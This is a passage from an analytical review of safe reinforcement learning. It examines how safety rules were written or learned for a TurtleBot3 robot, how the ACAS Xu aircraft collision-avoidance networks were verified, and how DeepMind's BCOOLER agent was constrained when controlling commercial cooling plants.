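Both times, the obstacle was close to beams x₂ and x₃. The intervals for x₄ are 0.35 apart, but neither lies inside ψ, so the difference doesn't count and CROP merges the rules. If x₀ had read between 0.95 and 1 in one collision and between 0.04 and 0.09 in the other, the gap of 0.86 would have kept them apart. (The paper's pseudocode compares a new rule only with stored rules whose range already contains the new observation. The example ignores this restriction.)

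The merged rule covers about 90 times as many combinations of readings as the two original rules together. CROP generalises this far from two collisions because ψ encodes the task-level knowledge that only short distances matter. A designer would need much more knowledge to write the rules.

### The test in an unseen arena

Marzari and colleagues tested CROP on a TurtleBot3 whose 21 laser beams cover all directions. They compared it with a penalty based on hand-written rules, a plain penalty for each collision, and Lagrangian PPO. They trained each method ten times, with fixed obstacles and with moving ones, and tested the policies in an arena not used in training. The robot could drive through the obstacles, and the cost counted collisions.

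| Method | Targets reached | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CROP | 8.8 ± 0.8 | 1.8 ± 0.9 |
| Collision penalty | 8.4 ± 1.5 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 4.0 ± 0.9 | 2.1 ± 1.6 |
| Hand-written rules | 8.2 ± 0.6 | 84.9 ± 28.6 |

The policies trained with hand-written rules had about 47 times the cost of those trained with CROP and 35 times the cost of those trained with the collision penalty. One or two failed training runs can't account for this, because with an average cost of 84.9 and a standard deviation of 28.6, at most one of the ten runs could have had a cost as low as 2.

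Nothing in training pointed to such a gap. With fixed obstacles, CROP's violation value was only 0.09 percentage points better than that of the hand-written rules. Marzari and colleagues convert this into 180 fewer collisions, but 180 is 0.09% of the 200,000 sampled points, so it counts wrong decisions at those points, not crashes. With moving obstacles, CROP's advantage was about 5.6 points.

Marzari and colleagues do not explain the 84.9. The most plausible explanation is that the hand-written rules left gaps. Where no rule applies, the penalty is zero, so a robot that can drive through obstacles has an incentive to take the short cut. In the training arenas, a few rules may have been enough to steer the robot onto routes that happened to be clear. An arena with different obstacles would put it in situations where it had never been penalized. The violation value would not reveal these gaps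 during training, because it reflects only situations that some rule covers.

An exact check of the trained policies supports this explanation. Marzari and colleagues measured how much each policy violated five hand-written rules. With fixed obstacles, the violation values totaled 1.89 for the policies trained with hand-written rules and 2.58 for those trained with the collision penalty. With moving obstacles, the totals were 1.83 and 2.17. The policies trained with hand-written rules violated the five rules less but collided far more often in the new arena, so most of their collisions probably happened in situations that the rules did not cover. CROP had the lowest totals, 1.74 and 1.66, although its training did not use these five rules.

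The earlier test by Marchesini and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Policies trained with hand-written rules and one generated rule collided less often in an unseen arena than policies trained with the collision penalty. In the CROP experiment, which had no generated rule to fill the gaps, the collision penalty did far better than the hand-written rules. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two tests used different arenas and different numbers of laser beams.

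These rules may also have been unusually narrow. Marzari and colleagues give an example of a hand-written rule about obstacles in front of a robot with five beams. It applies only if the middle beam reads at most 0.05, its two neighbours read between 0.03 and 0.08, and the outer two read at least 0.95. About one in three million combinations of readings meet these conditions. The front rule that Marchesini and colleagues used restricts only the middle beam and covers one combination in twenty. If the rules in the CROP experiment resembled the narrow example, the 84.9 is evidence against those rules more than against writing rules by hand.

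The plain collision penalty did nearly as well as CROP because it also misses no collisions. The simulator registers them all, whatever the shape of the obstacle. CROP also imposes its penalty only after a collision, so the two methods differ only in the size of the penalty. The difference in cost between them, 0.6, is less than twice its standard error, so ten runs are too few to show that CROP is safer. In this experiment, detecting every collision worked better than an incomplete set of rules and required less knowledge.

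### What collected rules still require

A defender of hand-written rules can reply that CROP only learns from accidents. A hand-written rule can penalise a policy before the robot has touched anything, whereas CROP has no rules until the first collision and deletes them after each episode. In the real world, such collisions might be acceptable for a small, slow robot, but not for a car. The experiments also relied on obstacles that a robot can drive through, which exist only in a simulator.

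CROP is limited in what it can do about unknown dynamics, because a simulator is itself a model of the dynamics and somebody must already know how the machine behaves to build one. CROP helps a designer whose model is too complicated to condense into a few rules, as with the four-legged robot, but not one who has no reliable model. The designer must also define what counts as a collision, though this is usually easy.

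*Improving Policy Optimization via ε-Retrain* (Marzari, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a successor to CROP, depends on the same kind of simulator. It also builds a small box around the observation before each violation, but it uses the boxes as starting points for further practice. At the start of each episode, the simulator places the agent in one of these boxes with a probability that falls during training. The method needs no danger interval ψ, and it merges two boxes only if their bounds are within β of each other for every input. Under this rule, the two collisions in the table would remain separate because their bounds for x₄ differ by 0.40. The designer has less to specify, but the method no longer distinguishes differences that matter from those that don't.

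Marzari and colleagues tried ε-retrain on jointed robots, for which they had considered hand-written rules infeasible. One was the "cheetah", a simulated running robot with six joints that had to stay below a speed limit. Such a limit is easy to define, but few people could say which forces on six joints will lead a robot to exceed it. Under Lagrangian PPO, the cheetah broke the limit in 33% of training steps. With ε-retrain added, the figure rounded to zero. For a one-legged hopping robot, the share fell from 57% to 4%.

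The results were worse for a simulated power grid, where the agent had to prevent overloads. ε-retrain raised the share of training steps with violations from 44% to 59% with the same Lagrangian algorithm, and from 58% to 79% with another, though it did make agents trained with a simple penalty safer. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes states near an unsafe one are also prone to violations, and that this can fail in highly non-linear systems such as power grids. For these systems, they use the exact values of the observation instead of a box. But without the box, a single accident reveals little about any other state. To draw a general rule from a collision, designers therefore have to know that the dynamics produce similar results in similar situations, which is obvious for a robot near a wall but not for a power grid.

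### Fitting a rule to labelled runs

Designers who know the form of a rule but not the numbers in it have another option. Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, start with a template in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities such as position and speed. The template might be "always stay to the left of c", where c is unknown. An expert supplies a few runs labelled safe or unsafe, and a search program looks for the value of c that minimises

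f = ½ · (share of safe runs that break the rule + share of unsafe runs that satisfy it)

Suppose the agent reached positions of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in three safe runs and 1.2 and 1.5 in two unsafe ones. With c = 0.95, the rule wrongly rejects one of the three safe runs and accepts neither unsafe run, so f = ½ · (1/3 + 0) ≈ 0.17. Any c between 1.0 and 1.2 gives f = 0, so the data don't determine where the boundary lies within that range.

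Yifru and Baheri therefore alternate between learning the rule and learning the policy. They train an agent under the current rule, then have the expert label its new runs. If the true boundary is 1.1 and the program has set c to 1.15, an agent that gains reward by going further right will soon cross the boundary. The expert labels that run unsafe, and the program lowers c. The process stops when the share of safe runs exceeds a chosen threshold, so it is better at correcting lax rules than overcautious ones. If the program had set c to 1.05, every run could be safe and the process would stop, even though the agent could safely go further.

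Writing the template still takes a good deal of knowledge. In one test task, an agent must avoid hazards on a flat surface. The template specifies that there are eight circular hazards and how large they are, so the program only has to find the 16 coordinates of their centres. With a template for the TurtleBot3, the designers would not have to measure the turning distance of 0.05, but they would still have to write "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward".

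Yifru and Baheri report that their agents performed almost as well as agents that knew the true constraints from the start. However, no human expert took part in the experiments. A program labelled the runs by checking them against the true constraint, so the labels contained no mistakes. The method also needs some unsafe runs to begin with, and it may produce more as the agent learns. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023), an earlier version for grid worlds, used an evolutionary algorithm to construct the formulas. Other researchers have learned both the template and its numbers from labelled examples. Yifru and Baheri object that such methods depend on large historical datasets, which can be dangerous to collect. But some fields, such as medicine, already have records of past decisions.

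### Finding where a trained network fails

Collisions in training also show where to look for faults in the finished policy. A shield could override the dangerous actions these faults cause, but Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) point out that this takes a lot of computation because the shield has to work while the system is running. Before the system runs, verification tools can map the regions where a trained network picks an unsafe action.

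*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, 2025) combines such a map with a layer that corrects the robot's actions. During training, the researchers record the observations and actions that lead to collisions. Afterwards, they define a safety property for the area around each of these observations. A program then lists, with high but not perfect confidence, the parts of each area where the network picks the unsafe action. The collisions come from training, but Marzari and colleagues say they define the properties "manually", so the method brings back some of the handwork that CROP had removed.

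The correcting layer uses a control barrier function, a function h that is positive as long as the robot is safe. It is based on the robot's distance from an obstacle:

h = ‖p − p_obs‖² − d_safe²

Here p is the robot's position, p_obs is the obstacle's position and d_safe is the distance to keep. The layer limits how fast h can fall by requiring dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0, where α is a function that grows with h. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. If a robot must stay 0.3 metres from an obstacle straight ahead, then at a distance of 0.5 metres, h is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. Driving towards the obstacle at speed v changes h at a rate of −2 · 0.5 · v = −v, so the robot may drive at no more than 0.16 m/s. At 0.4 metres, the limit is about 0.09 m/s, and at 0.3 metres the robot has to stop. If the policy outputs a higher speed, the layer makes the smallest change to speed and steering that satisfies the condition.

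In tests on a real TurtleBot3, averaged over ten trajectories, the layer reduced the collision rate from 24.9% to zero and raised the success rate from 72.7% to 100%. If each trajectory counts as one trial, ten without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence. The layer also prevented all collisions in simulation, where Marzari and colleagues tested each policy on 100 trajectories. *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, by Marzari, Trotti and colleagues, reports results for a simulated boat that monitors water quality. With plain PPO, the collision rate fell from 11.2% to zero and the success rate rose from 84.2% to 87.0%.

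It is unclear how much the map of network failures contributed to these results. Marzari and colleagues compare policies with and without the layer, but they do not test a layer that simply enforces a distance from every obstacle the sensors detect, which might have prevented most of the collisions. They also treat obstacles as stationary in the formula and leave changing environments to future work.

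They present their framework as an alternative to methods that rely heavily on domain knowledge, but the correcting layer needs a model of the dynamics to predict how an action will change h. The TurtleBot3 model consists of three short equations for position and heading. The boat model has twelve state variables and includes drag coefficients from a high-fidelity simulator, so it requires far more knowledge of the dynamics than the three hand-written rules for the TurtleBot3 did. They also set the minimum value of d_safe by hand, based on the precision of the sensors.

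## Aircraft collision avoidance

The layer that corrects the TurtleBot3's actions depends on a model of how the robot moves. Designers had similar models of how aircraft move long before anyone trained a neural network to avoid collisions. If designers of safety-critical systems typically know enough to write rules, that should be evident in aircraft collision avoidance.

Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and gives instructions for avoiding it. A newer family of systems, ACAS X, is meant to improve on TCAS. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, instructs pilots to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also give instructions to turn. It first flew in 2014 on Ikhana, a NASA drone, according to *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018).

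### Seven variables and five advisories

The part of ACAS Xu that handles turns describes an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder, by seven variables:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet;
- θ, the direction of the intruder in radians, anticlockwise from the aircraft's own heading;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own;
- v_own, the aircraft's speed in feet per second;
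- v_int, the intruder's speed;
- τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation;
- a_prev, the previous advisory.

The system gives one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" means no turn is necessary. The other four are weak turns to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns to the left or right at 3 degrees per second.

Recognising the situation is easier for the aircraft than for the TurtleBot3, whose laser scan doesn't show how fast a cylinder is moving. The aircraft's sensors are still imperfect, so the system considers several possible states, weights each by its likelihood, and picks the advisory with the best average score.

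The harmful outcome is also easy to define. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) defines a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically (about 150 and 30 metres). The unsafe region is therefore a flat cylinder around the aircraft, and a designer can specify it without knowing how aircraft turn.

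### From a model to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu did not write its advice by hand. They chose costs, modelled how aircraft move, and had a computer work out the best advisory for every state. Julian and Kochenderfer explain the calculation for HorizontalCAS, a simplified open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS Xu. In their model, an aircraft that receives the advisory "strong left" turns at 2 to 4 degrees per second, and the intruder turns at up to 1 degree per second in either direction. The middle of each range has a probability of 0.5 and the two extremes 0.25 each. The reward function penalises near mid-air collisions, but also alerts and changes of direction. The program then repeatedly updates a score for each advisory a in each state s:

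Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The score is the immediate reward plus the expected score of the best advisory one second later. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a near collision and 1 point for a turn advisory (these numbers are invented), and that a turn would remove the danger. If there is a 25% chance that the intruder will turn into the aircraft's path, the expected penalty for staying on course is 25 points, so the system advises a turn. If the chance is 0.5%, the expected penalty is only half a point, so the system gives no alert. The designers accept a little risk to avoid constant alarms, and even the best advice under their model does not rule out a near collision.

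The ACAS Xu scores filled a table of hundreds of gigabytes. Julian and colleagues worked with a downsampled version of 120 million states and five scores per state, which still exceeded 2 GB. They estimated that the table had to be smaller than 120 MB to run on older certified avionics, so they trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. Training penalized errors more heavily if they would change the preferred advisory. The network needed only 2.4 MB, and its best advisory differed from the table's in 2% of states, but it was 50 times slower. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, which were slightly faster than the table.

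In ten million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.47 in 10,000 with the table and 1.45 in 10,000 with the final networks. The networks reversed the direction of their advice slightly more often. By these measures the compression worked, but it made the system harder to check. An engineer can in principle go through a table entry by entry, but a network also produces advice for all the points between entries, and no number of simulations can cover them all.

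### Three properties and the knowledge behind them

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties and a program to test whether the networks satisfy them for every input in a range. Two of the five researchers, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the compression, so the team had first-hand knowledge of the system.

Property 3 is about an intruder that is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

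1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800 and −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 and ψ ≥ 3.10 and v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960 ⟹ a ≠ clear of conflict

A heading difference of 3.10 radians is almost a half-turn, so the aircraft are flying nearly head-on. To write this property, a designer has to know that aircraft flying at each other will collide, but doesn't need to know how well they turn. Any turn, left or right, satisfies the property.

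The property also applies very late, when the aircraft are less than a second from meeting and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. A strong turn moves an aircraft sideways by little more than 20 feet in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whichever advisory the network gives, so every such state is already dangerous.

A property that required an aircraft to turn early enough would depend on the dynamics, as the 25 metres did in the braking car example. Suppose both aircraft fly head-on at 1,000 feet per second. After t seconds of a strong turn, an aircraft has moved sideways by about 26t² feet, so it needs about 4.4 seconds to move 500 feet. The gap closes by roughly 8,700 feet in that time, so the turn has to begin at least that far away. Katz and colleagues could leave the timing to the table that the networks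 imitate. The designers of the TurtleBot3's rules had no such table, and their threshold of 0.05 relies on more knowledge of the dynamics than property 3 does.

Property 5 specifies which way to turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left:

250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400 and 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4 and −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.136592 and 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400 and 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400 ⟹ a = strong right

It applies to the single network for τ = 0 and a previous advisory of "clear of conflict". The designer knows from geometry that a right turn leads away from traffic on the left. At these distances and without vertical separation, a near mid-air collision has already happened by definition, but turning away is still sensible because the aircraft have not yet touched.

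Property 8 has little to do with harm. It applies when the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for about 100 seconds, the previous advisory was "weak left", and the intruder is behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction:

0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60,760 and −3.141592 ≤ θ ≤ −2.356194 and −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1 and 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200 ⟹ a = clear of conflict or a = weak left

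The designers wanted steady advice, so the network may continue or end the weak turn, but it should not suddenly advise a different one.

### Which properties held

Each network contains 300 units that output max(0, x), so each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If it were known which units did which, the network would be a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could search for an input that violates the property. Trying every combination would take up to 2³⁰⁰ searches. Reluplex instead allows a unit's input and output values to be temporarily inconsistent, repairs them as it searches, and tries the unit's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. If the search rules out every violating input, the property holds.

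| Property | Networks tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | held for 41, undecided for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advisory | 36 | held for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | held for all |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead and flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | held for all |
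| 5. Close intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | held |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | undecided |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | violated |
| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | held |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | held |

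The proofs were slow, with property 6 taking 50 hours for a single network. Reluplex also calculates with rounded numbers, so Katz and colleagues do not claim that its proofs are certain.

The violation of property 8 was a real fault. The network's output differed from the table, simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to fix it by retraining. Property 2 is harder to reconcile with the claim that designers know what to require. It applies when the intruder is more than 55,947 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and flying at 60 feet per second or less, while the aircraft itself is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. Nearly every network violated it somewhere in that range. Katz and colleagues explain that the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advisory, and they report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. So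 either the team had written a rule that the system did not need, or it relaxed its standard once the networks had failed. Either possibility is a problem for the claim, because these designers had a complete model and a table of correct answers.

Most of the properties also cover very few of the possible inputs. Property 3 applies to about one in 40 million input combinations, counting all distances up to 60,760 feet and the full range of directions and speeds. Property 7 covers every input of its network, but Reluplex ran out of time checking it. Julian and Kochenderfer later called properties of this kind "only sanity checks" that do not guarantee safety over time, since a network could satisfy all ten and still advise a turn too late or reverse its advice halfway through an encounter.

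### Checking whole encounters

In 2019, Julian and Kochenderfer combined the HorizontalCAS networks with a model of both aircraft. They did the same for VerticalCAS, a similar system that advises climbs and descents. They divided the range of inputs into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks might give in each cell. They then used the advisories and the limits on how aircraft move to calculate which cells the encounter could reach one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing or included a near collision.

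VerticalCAS was proved safe on the assumption that the intruder flies level. The proof held when the aircraft's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 ft/s², but the method could not prove safety at 6 ft/s². When the pilot's response was delayed by three seconds, the network would advise a descent while the pilot was still following an older advisory to climb, and would then reverse its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer solved this problem with a rule that prevents a second reversal. They found that the rule was needed only when they modelled the pilot as well as the network.

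HorizontalCAS passed under stricter assumptions. The aircraft flew at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185, the aircraft turned at exactly the expected rates, and the intruder flew straight. Under these conditions, the two always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart. The proof failed when the turn rates deviated slightly. After the researchers retrained the networks to give more alerts, the proof held for deviations of up to 0.2 degrees per second, although the model that produced the advice allows the intruder to turn at up to 1 degree per second.

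The proof therefore covers only a fifth of the turning that the designers had considered possible, and nobody knows what a real intruder will do. Julian and Kochenderfer also could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. They point out that their method can never guarantee safety against an intruder at least as manoeuvrable as the aircraft, because the intruder could chase it. As with other multi-step methods, the proof may also fail even though the system is safe. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) similarly objects that a system will fail such an analysis because of movements that aircraft are very unlikely to make. But leaving out those movements requires an estimate of how unlikely they are, which is again a model of the intruder.

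HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS are stand-ins for ACAS X systems. The 45 ACAS Xu networks that Katz and colleagues had checked did worse when *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) tested them in whole encounters. Every assumption in the tests favoured the system: the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed each advisory at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

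Bak and Tran searched backwards from near collisions. They started with a group of states in which the aircraft were less than 500 feet apart with no vertical separation, and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier for each possible advisory. They then ran the networks on these earlier states and discarded any where the networks would not have given that advisory. They repeated this second by second until no states were left, which proved that group safe, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range. In the second case, they had found a complete path from a harmless beginning to a near collision. To keep the number of states finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. They then replayed each path without rounding to see whether the original system also failed.

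Bak and Tran usually found a near collision in less than a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was slow, and the networks commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the two still came too close. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range or an additional "do not turn" advisory might help. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back in. Evaluations of such systems usually compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. This comparison can hide a case like the second one because the near collisions that the system causes are offset by those it prevents.

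In a third encounter, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision, just as the angle giving the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π. Both values mean straight behind, but they are far apart as network inputs. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause of the failure. None of the ten properties tests for it, and a designer could understand how aircraft fly very well and still not think of it.

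Random simulation was much less effective at finding these failures. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters at constant altitude, and one per 21 million when the altitude difference was changing.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under restricted conditions. A version of the networks that rounds its inputs passed in about a minute at the speeds used with HorizontalCAS, 200 and 185 feet per second. It also passed for all intruder speeds when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners cruise, and the original networks had a near collision at 964 feet per second. The proofs apply only to the rounded version, so an aircraft would have to use that version to rely on them. Bak and Tran did not run the same test on the table that the networks learned to copy, so it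 is unclear how many of the failures come from compressing the table and how many from the table's own advice.

### The system and the benchmark in 2026

ACAS Xu has become an official standard. The US aviation standards body RTCA (2020) published it as the 1,935-page DO-386, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published it as ED-275. In a March status report, the US aviation regulator, FAA (2026), links DO-386 to an order on detect-and-avoid equipment that it signed in February. The trade publication Unmanned Airspace quotes a manufacturer's chief executive saying the new rules include a class of radar designed to support ACAS Xu. In June, the FAA also listed a standard for another variant, ACAS Xr, but that standard did not yet have a document number.

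The networks have not reached the same status. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the open-source versions as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. The near collisions that Bak and Tran found are therefore evidence about an early prototype, not about equipment built to the standard. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports an attempt to shrink the tables without neural networks by storing them as graphs of yes-or-no decisions.

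The prototype is still used, however, to test verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes the 45 networks and the original ten properties, and now applies the first four properties to every network. According to the competition report, the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

### How the aircraft case shaped later work

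The rules for the TurtleBot3 have the same form as the aircraft properties. Marchesini and colleagues list the Reluplex paper in their references. In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues still cite Katz and colleagues for the search for a violating input and the proof that it is hard.

A benchmark with ready-made properties let researchers work on faster verification without asking where the properties came from. This probably helped make it seem unremarkable to assume that designers have task-level knowledge, and Marchesini and colleagues could fairly say that the verification literature shared this assumption. But the aircraft designers had a precise definition of harm, a probabilistic model of both aircraft and a table with the preferred advisory for 120 million states, whereas the designers of the TurtleBot3's front rule had a measured turning distance.

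## Cooling plants run by reinforcement learning

Staff who run cooling plants in large buildings know from experience which temperatures and pressures are acceptable, though they have no table of correct answers like the one behind the aircraft networks. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned this experience into limits for a learning agent. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building controls supplier Trane Technologies, tested the agent on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

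### What the agent controls

A chiller plant produces cold water, which absorbs heat from the air in the building and comes back warmer. The chiller works like a refrigerator and moves this heat into a second loop of water. Pumps carry that water to cooling towers outside, where evaporation removes the heat.

In most plants, a program called the Sequence of Operations decides which machines run and sets a target, or setpoint, for each. Its rules come from experience and basic physics. The agent, BCOOLER, takes over these decisions. Every five minutes it reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, which at one site included:

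- the temperature of the water leaving each of three chillers, between 40 and 52°F (4 to 11°C);
- the number of chillers, towers and pumps in use;
- the flow of water to the towers, between 700 and 5,400 gallons per minute.

The settings interact. Running the towers harder, for example, uses more power, but the colder water lets the chillers use less. The Sequence of Operations handled this trade-off with coarse rules, and BCOOLER saved energy by adjusting the balance to the conditions.

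The agent's reward is the negative of the plant's energy use. This reward alone would teach the agent to switch everything off, so only the limits keep the building cool.

### Limits on settings and limits on outcomes

Luo and colleagues gave BCOOLER 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the measurements that result from them. An action limit might be "set chiller 1 to at most 42°F". The program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings at each step and leaves out any that break an action limit, so the agent cannot issue a forbidden setting, however badly it has learned.

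An outcome limit might be "the water at this sensor must not exceed 45°F". Whether a setting satisfies it depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and the condition of the machines, so the agent needs a prediction. Ten neural networks, trained on data from the plant, each predict the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes. The program discards a combination of settings if

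μ + ασ > u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, u is the limit, and α is 1. In this invented example, the limit is 45°F:

| Settings | Average prediction (μ) | Standard deviation (σ) | μ + σ | Predicted power | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 44.2°F | 0.3°F | 44.5°F | 420 kW | kept |
| B | 44.6°F | 0.6°F | 45.2°F | 400 kW | discarded |
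| C | 43.5°F | 0.2°F | 43.7°F | 450 kW | kept |

B would use the least power, and its average prediction is below the limit, but the agent rules it out because the networks' predictions for it differ too much. The agent normally picks A, which uses the least power of the remaining options. In 5% of steps, it instead tries a promising option with less certain predictions, in order to learn.

The safety margin is thin, because even if σ measured the prediction error correctly and the errors were normally distributed, settings exactly at the cut-off would exceed the limit about one time in six. The networks' predictions can also agree and all be wrong. The Sequence of Operations had used many of the same settings throughout the historical data, so early networks learned to predict from the measurements alone. Such a network predicts the same temperature for every option, so the filter keeps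 all the options or none.

Luo and colleagues caught this fault because they knew how the plant should respond. They and cooling experts wrote down a few dozen relationships, such as that two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs little cooling. They then tested whether the networks reproduced these relationships, and the tests became the main criterion for deploying a new version. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recommends building similar knowledge into the model, such as that a greater heat load should never reduce the predicted cooling power. In both cases, experts contribute knowledge of the dynamics without having to write a full model.

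The networks could not predict the later effects of switching a chiller on or off. To prevent wear, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose the agent switches one off at 10:00 and the building fills up at 10:30. The chiller has to stay off until noon, and the building gets too warm. The plant was within all its limits at 10:00, and a 15-minute forecast would have shown nothing wrong, but switching off the chiller put the plant in a dangerous state. Luo and colleagues therefore used expert knowledge and past data to write rules by hand for the number of chillers running, and left the other settings to the learned model.

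### Writing down what the staff knew

The staff had no finished list of limits, so Luo and colleagues compiled one for BCOOLER with Trane and the facility managers, who had never had to express their constraints so rigorously. Managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but found it very hard to list every such situation in advance. One temperature limit was calculated from six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager, using several nested minimums and maximums.

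Some limits contradicted each other. In an invented example, one rule requires at least 3,000 gallons per minute when three chillers run, and another allows at most 2,800 when only two pumps run. Each rule is reasonable, but if the third pump is out for repair when the building needs all three chillers, no permitted action is left. BCOOLER sometimes had no permitted action, and the team had to work out with Trane which limits conflicted.

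Other limits were stricter than the plant needed. When the researchers compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old controller, the Sequence of Operations, they found several cases in which the old controller took actions that BCOOLER's limits forbade. BCOOLER would have taken the same actions without those limits, so the researchers relaxed them. Some outcome limits were so tight that both controllers broke them.

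Overly strict limits are fairly easy to find this way, because the agent runs out of options or uses more energy than the old controller. A missing limit produces neither sign. The old controller may never have come near the situation the limit should cover, and the omission shows up only when the agent gets there. The revisions that Luo and colleagues describe are therefore better evidence that they removed unnecessary limits than that their final list was complete.

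Measurement errors made some limits unreliable. The researchers found that some sensors used different units from the limits. If a limit is 45°F and the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 10°C (50°F) appears to be far below the limit. Sensors also drift. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor that the limit referred to. With a setpoint of 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to bring the water to the permitted 45°F. A hand-written rule against setpoints above 45°F would have wasted energy here. If the chiller's sensor had drifted the other way, the same rule would have let the water get too warm. If the main sensor is faulty, the agent can keep its reading within the limit while the real temperature is too high.

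### The live trials

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and the Sequence of Operations controlled the plant on alternate days, and the researchers ignored the first two hours after each change. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It saved least when the weather was hot and demand was high, probably because there are few ways to run machines that are near full capacity.

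The comparison was demanding because Trane had tuned the Sequence of Operations before the trials. BCOOLER also kept most of the outcome limits about as often as the Sequence of Operations did. This is a good result for a new controller, but both controllers sometimes missed the limits, which were therefore only targets. Luo and colleagues accepted small violations because they had found it very hard to get the managers to put a price on a violation, and impossible to guarantee that none would occur.

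The trials don't show how much each precaution contributed. The team changed the software while the trials were running and had too little time to test versions with and without each change.

### Returning to the old controller

The Sequence of Operations remained in place throughout. BCOOLER only sent recommendations, and the plant began to follow them when an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the old rules if BCOOLER

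- exceeded a limit by more than a tolerated amount;
- found no permitted action, because of a bug or conflicting limits;
- made recommendations that worried the researchers or Trane.

An operator then had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume. The last condition helps when a limit is missing, because staff can object to a decision even if they never wrote a rule against it.

The plant might return to its old rules only after a violation, whereas a shield intervenes beforehand. That is acceptable if temperatures change slowly and a small excess does no damage, but a car that has already left its lane may not have time to recover.

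The old controller also has a track record that few robots or cars can match. According to *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023), rule-based controllers have kept data centres at suitable temperatures for many years, while a learning agent is most dangerous early on, when it is still exploring. However, a fallback has to start from whatever state the agent leaves the plant in. For example, if BCOOLER has just switched off a chiller, the Sequence of Operations can't restart it without breaking the two-hour rule.

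### Google's data centres

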